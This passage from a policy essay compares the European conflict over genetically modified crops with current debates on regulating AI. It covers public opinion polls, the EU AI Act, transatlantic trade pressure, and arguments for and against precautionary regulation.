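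The writers also disagree about whether conflict is bad in itself. Marchant and Giddings see it as mostly waste. Mohorčich cites the political scientist Thomas Bernauer, who argues that polarization between countries splits the market and reduces the return on research. Blue and Hogan reply that cooperation is "not inherently healthy", since conflict helps to shape policy. The Green Revolution gives them some support. It met little organized opposition, but India's focus on the new wheat led to damaging neglect of other crops, such as pulses. Critics might have forced the government to notice sooner, though they might also have delayed the grain. Someone can want less conflict without wanting less regulation. Bernauer, who hoped to rescue the market for GMOs, recommended mandatory labels, strong independent regulators and tougher liability laws.

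Farmers who could not plant GMOs because of the delay probably missed out on some benefits. Marchant cites an estimate that the crops reduced pesticide spraying worldwide by 493 million pounds, or 7 percent, between 1996 and 2005. Farmers in Brazil and India planted smuggled seeds before their governments allowed it, which suggests the seeds were profitable. The larger loss may be in staple foods. Companies developed modified wheat and rice in the 1990s but never released them to farmers, and Paarlberg and colleagues blame this on the many governments that copied Europe's caution.

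European regulation cannot fully explain why modified crops failed, because modified wheat and potatoes also failed in the United States, which had no moratorium. American restaurant chains told potato farmers that they feared campaigns against their french fries, and Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz rejected modified ingredients in 1999. Nobody knows how much food the missing crops would have produced. This record is also hard for Harrison's readers to use, because delay is the purpose of their campaign. GMO farmers' losses are weak evidence of what people would lose from a pause in AI, or what harm it might prevent.

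## How well the comparison fits AI

Debates over a new technology often draw on comparisons with older ones. Early arguments about nanotechnology cited asbestos and GMOs, as Matthijs Maas notes in LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. Maas thinks such comparisons can affect which inventions people pursue, how scholars study their effects, which problems politicians take up, which remedies they consider, and how courts apply the law. In American copyright cases, for example, artists have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Some defenders instead compare a generator to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A judge who accepts the inspector comparison may conclude that copyright law does not cover training the generator.

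These effects can be modest. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" were keener on law-and-order measures than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups wanted them. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine calls stories "central drivers" of AI law, which seems too strong if the effect is usually this small.

Maas lists 55 comparisons for AI, including electricity, animals, slaves and nuclear weapons, but not GMOs. He warns that choosing one obscures the others and may leave out an important trait of the technology. For example, calling AI a product makes product-safety law look sufficient, although some dangers arise during development, before anything is on sale. The GMO comparison could lead to the same mistake because so much of the conflict over GMOs was about food in shops.

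The nuclear comparison has had far more attention than the GMO one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, and comes mostly from private companies. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, provide examples of failed policies, or make radical proposals respectable. After 1945, for example, governments seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. People who want to pause AI could similarly cite the European moratorium on GMOs as a precedent.

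One weakness of Hatz's defense is that if similarities and differences are both instructive, no comparison can fail. Differences are also informative only to people who already know enough about AI to notice them. Still, GMOs resemble AI in some ways that nuclear weapons do not. Private companies developed GMOs, people disagreed about the danger, and ordinary consumers had to decide whether to use them.

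### Experts who are worried

Grotto writes in *Genetically Modified Organisms* that most scientists considered the technology safe, but there is no similar consensus about AI today. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, which Monsanto seems unlikely to have done in 1998.

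In both cases, the science was uncertain early on. But uncertainty about AI goes deeper, because experts often cannot explain how a system produces its results. Parson and colleagues noted in 2019 that two prominent commentators had compared the field to alchemy. AI also changes faster than crops do. A regulator who has tested a modified soybean can expect the next harvest to be much the same, but one who approves an AI model may still know little about its successor.

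Companies can have selfish reasons to ask for regulation, such as raising their competitors' costs. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024), in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, count this among the factors that made AI a political issue in the EU. They also describe a more innocent motive in the American aviation industry, which lobbied for federal rules in the 1920s because passengers and investors were staying away. The first rules for commercial flying came in 1926. Aviation may be a better precedent than GMOs for why AI companies ask for regulation.

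Supporters of GMOs could hope that the public would worry less once it understood the science, but a public that listened more closely to AI experts might worry more. A government that treats worry about AI as a failure of science education would be repeating a strategy that worked badly for GMOs and is harder to justify for AI.

### Useful and distrusted

European shoppers saw no benefit in the first GMOs, so a more useful technology might win people over. Americans are using AI more. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who used it every day in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November, while the share who never used it personally fell from 51 to 38 percent. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent.

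But the use of AI has not led to public approval. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow. More people in the same survey expected AI to affect them and society negatively than positively, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization, 64 percent said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".

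These polls show that concern is high, but they are poor evidence that it grew during 2026. The two questions were worded differently, and 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Better evidence comes from Gallup (2026), which asks each year whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with at least some trust fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026, though it was higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

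Worry about jobs helps explain how people can both use AI and fear it. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate at all hours. A chatbot that helps him write letters would not make up for losing his job. GMOs saved farmers money while shoppers faced whatever risk there was. An employer may likewise save money with AI while a worker bears the risk, even if the worker also enjoys using AI at home.

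Refusing AI is also harder than refusing modified soy. European shoppers could easily buy something else, and supermarkets soon stopped selling it. The large buyers of AI include employers who hope to save on labor, and they have much less reason to drop it when the public is unhappy than supermarkets did. Opponents of AI will therefore probably have to rely on politics more than opponents of GMOs did.

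Polls about "AI" as a whole may also hide differences in how people view its uses. Europeans accepted genetically engineered medicines much more readily than modified food. Pew's survey covered chatbots, smart speakers and doorbells with AI features, and someone who likes one of these may still object to software that screens job applicants.

### Where the camps form

The GMO conflict was mainly between countries. Within the United States, worry about AI's speed has not divided the parties much. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. Few Americans think either party has an advantage on the issue, according to Ortutay and Sanders, although 67 percent disapprove of President Trump's handling of it.

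The parties differ more over whom to trust. Gallup found that Republicans trust businesses with AI more than other groups do. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a reversal in which Democrats have become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that most Democrats and independents doubted the government, while Republicans were divided. Democrats may just distrust a government run by Trump, in which case the pattern could reverse under the next Democratic president. But the difference could lead to partisan polarization, especially if AI becomes a regular campaign issue. Data centers were already a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 midterms.

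Broad agreement among voters does not guarantee a law. About 8 in 10 Americans think their government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About as many wanted mandatory labels on GMOs in 1999, yet Congress passed no labeling law until 2016. But the labeling poll did not measure how strongly people felt, whereas the 8 in 10 in the AI poll called human control "extremely" or "very" important. Politicians may therefore move faster on AI.

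Opinion on AI may be dividing along national lines too. Osoba's workshop paper *Technocultural Pluralism* (2019) cites surveys in which attitudes to privacy vary by country even after researchers account for people's experience with technology. It also describes a system that Chinese developers trained to guess from photographs of faces whether someone was a criminal. The developers thought this perfectly acceptable, but many American commentators strongly objected. Osoba admits that nobody knows how typical those developers were of their country. This is much weaker evidence of a national divide than the 1995 polls on genetic engineering.

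### How distrust becomes law

Guitton and colleagues divide the regulation of a new technology into five phases:

- **Laissez-faire:** the technology spreads and politicians pay little attention.
- **Awareness:** people discuss its effects, and officials start to apply existing rules.
- **Politicization:** politicians decide that it poses risks that may need new rules.
- **Regulation:** lawmakers and lobbyists fight over what those rules will be.
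- **Cool-off:** officials apply and enforce the rules.

They think distrust helps push a technology from awareness into politicization, and that very few issues ever return to laissez-faire.

For AI, they place the change in 2016. In March, a Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, years before experts expected it, and Microsoft withdrew a chatbot after 16 hours because it was posting offensive messages. The White House began preparing for AI in May. In October 2017, the EU's national leaders asked the European Commission to act, and an expert group followed in 2018. The group's first report, in April 2019, contained the word "trust" 145 times in 41 pages. The EU entered the regulation phase when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

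The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, so by this scheme the EU has begun to enter the cool-off phase. The United States is harder to place. Its politicians treat AI as a political issue, and several states have passed their own laws, but Congress has passed nothing comparable to the AI Act. At the federal level, the country is somewhere between politicization and regulation.

The evidence that distrust caused any of this is weak. Guitton and colleagues infer distrust partly from official promises to "build" trust, but in the same documents officials often express fear that Europe would fall behind. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission warned of a brain drain and of Europe becoming a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere. Guitton and colleagues contrast AI with supermarket self-checkouts, which people seem not to distrust and which the EU has not tried to regulate. But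 self-checkouts differ from AI in so many other ways that the comparison shows little about the effect of distrust. Guitton and colleagues claim only that distrust makes politicization more likely when other conditions are present.

GMOs do not fit the sequence well either. The politics were most intense years after the EU's first GMO directive, and they changed how governments used it. If AI follows the same course, the fiercest arguments over the AI Act may come during what Guitton and colleagues call "cool-off."

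### The AI Act and American pressure

GMO rules depend on the breeding technique or the plant's traits, while the AI Act's rules depend mostly on what people use a system for. The Act bans some uses, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques in ways that can harm them. It classifies some others as high-risk, such as deciding who gets into a school or gets a job. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.

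Lawmakers had to revise this scheme before finishing it because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a general chatbot has no single use to classify it by. The final Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. This is close to process-based regulation, because the way a developer made the model triggers extra duties before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do, though a better one than genetic engineering is to whether a crop is harmful.

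With AI, as with GMOs, the White House wants a mostly American industry to grow, but its reasons have changed. Trump resists a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, whereas in the GMO conflict Washington was mainly defending exports. European governments want an AI industry too, just as France, Germany and Spain once wanted a biotechnology industry. The transatlantic disagreement over AI is therefore partly about how to build an industry that both sides want.

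The trade conflict has also taken a different form. The SPS Agreement, the main basis of the American case against the GMO moratorium, cannot be used against rules on software, so American officials have used speeches and threats instead. In February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. A tariff threat works faster than a WTO case, but it produces no neutral finding about which rules are justified.

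### Whether precaution suits language models

Bronwyn Howell, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, believes the EU has chosen the wrong way to regulate AI. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) compares the AI Act with drug approval. A drug company tests a product under controlled conditions, shows that it meets a standard, and watches for side effects after sale. This could work for older AI systems that do one well-defined job, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce endlessly varied output, and people use them in ways the developer never imagined.

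Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, concludes that risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI systems. Howell favors rules for particular uses, and compensation and insurance when harm occurs.

Stirling and colleagues, who defended GMO regulation, also distinguished risk from uncertainty but thought uncertainty called for more care. Howell thinks elaborate precautions are wasteful under uncertainty because nobody knows what to guard against. Both arguments depend on how bad the worst outcome could be. Compensation is a reasonable remedy when a chatbot gives poor tax advice, but a much worse one after a catastrophe, when there may be nobody able to pay.

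The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) had already argued for acting earlier. In Kolt's view, markets are unlikely to deal with harms that spread across a whole society, because the companies building AI do not bear those harms and so have little incentive to install adequate safeguards. Kolt also criticizes the AI Act, but for concentrating on immediate risks and neglecting larger, longer-term ones.

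Insurance has a further problem, because an insurer needs some idea of how likely a loss is and how large it could be, and Howell says this knowledge is missing. Nuclear liability laws offer a partial solution. According to Hatz, they often make the plant's operator liable, cap the amount owed, and require insurance or a government guarantee. But a guarantee leaves taxpayers with part of the risk, so the government still has good reason to inspect the plant. The EU planned a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to get compensation, but in 2025 the Commission decided to withdraw it.

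Howell's objection is strongest against long checklists for ordinary uses of language models, and weaker against testing a new model for a few specific dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because developers can name those dangers in advance. Such tests are still worth running even though they will miss some harms.

### Whether good policy could prevent a split

Anyone who looks to the GMO conflict for advice must assume that different decisions could have led to a better outcome. Osoba gives a reason to doubt that different decisions could do the same for AI. He expects the world's "technocultures", his term for technologies together with the cultures around them, to stay different and keep causing friction between regulators.

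AI systems learn from data, and privacy laws determine which data developers may use. The EU, China and Russia restrict the export of data about their citizens, which encourages local companies to build systems from local data. Governments of populous countries also have bargaining power, because a company that wants their citizens as customers has to accept their rules. Osoba thinks that both the systems and the rules will differ more between regions over time. He compares this to language, which still varies around the world after thousands of years of contact.

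Osoba calls his forecast "less-than-ironclad". One of his own examples, however, is California borrowing ideas from the EU's data protection law, which shows that contact between technocultures can also bring rules closer together. Large language models have probably weakened his mechanism too, because developers train them on text from many countries and then sell the same model around the world. The GMO conflict gives limited support to a cultural explanation, because France changed sides quickly and American and European rules later converged.

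Osoba does not think lasting differences have to be harmful. For example, they let a poorer country adapt a technology to its own problems. A government could accept that its rules will differ from its neighbors' and still try to prevent a trade war over the differences.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the votes on individual products that made the GMO moratorium possible. For most high-risk uses, developers check that their own systems meet the requirements, and national authorities can step in later if a system proves dangerous. Even if European opinion turned sharply against AI, a few governments could not bring about a moratorium by withholding their votes and would have to change the law instead.
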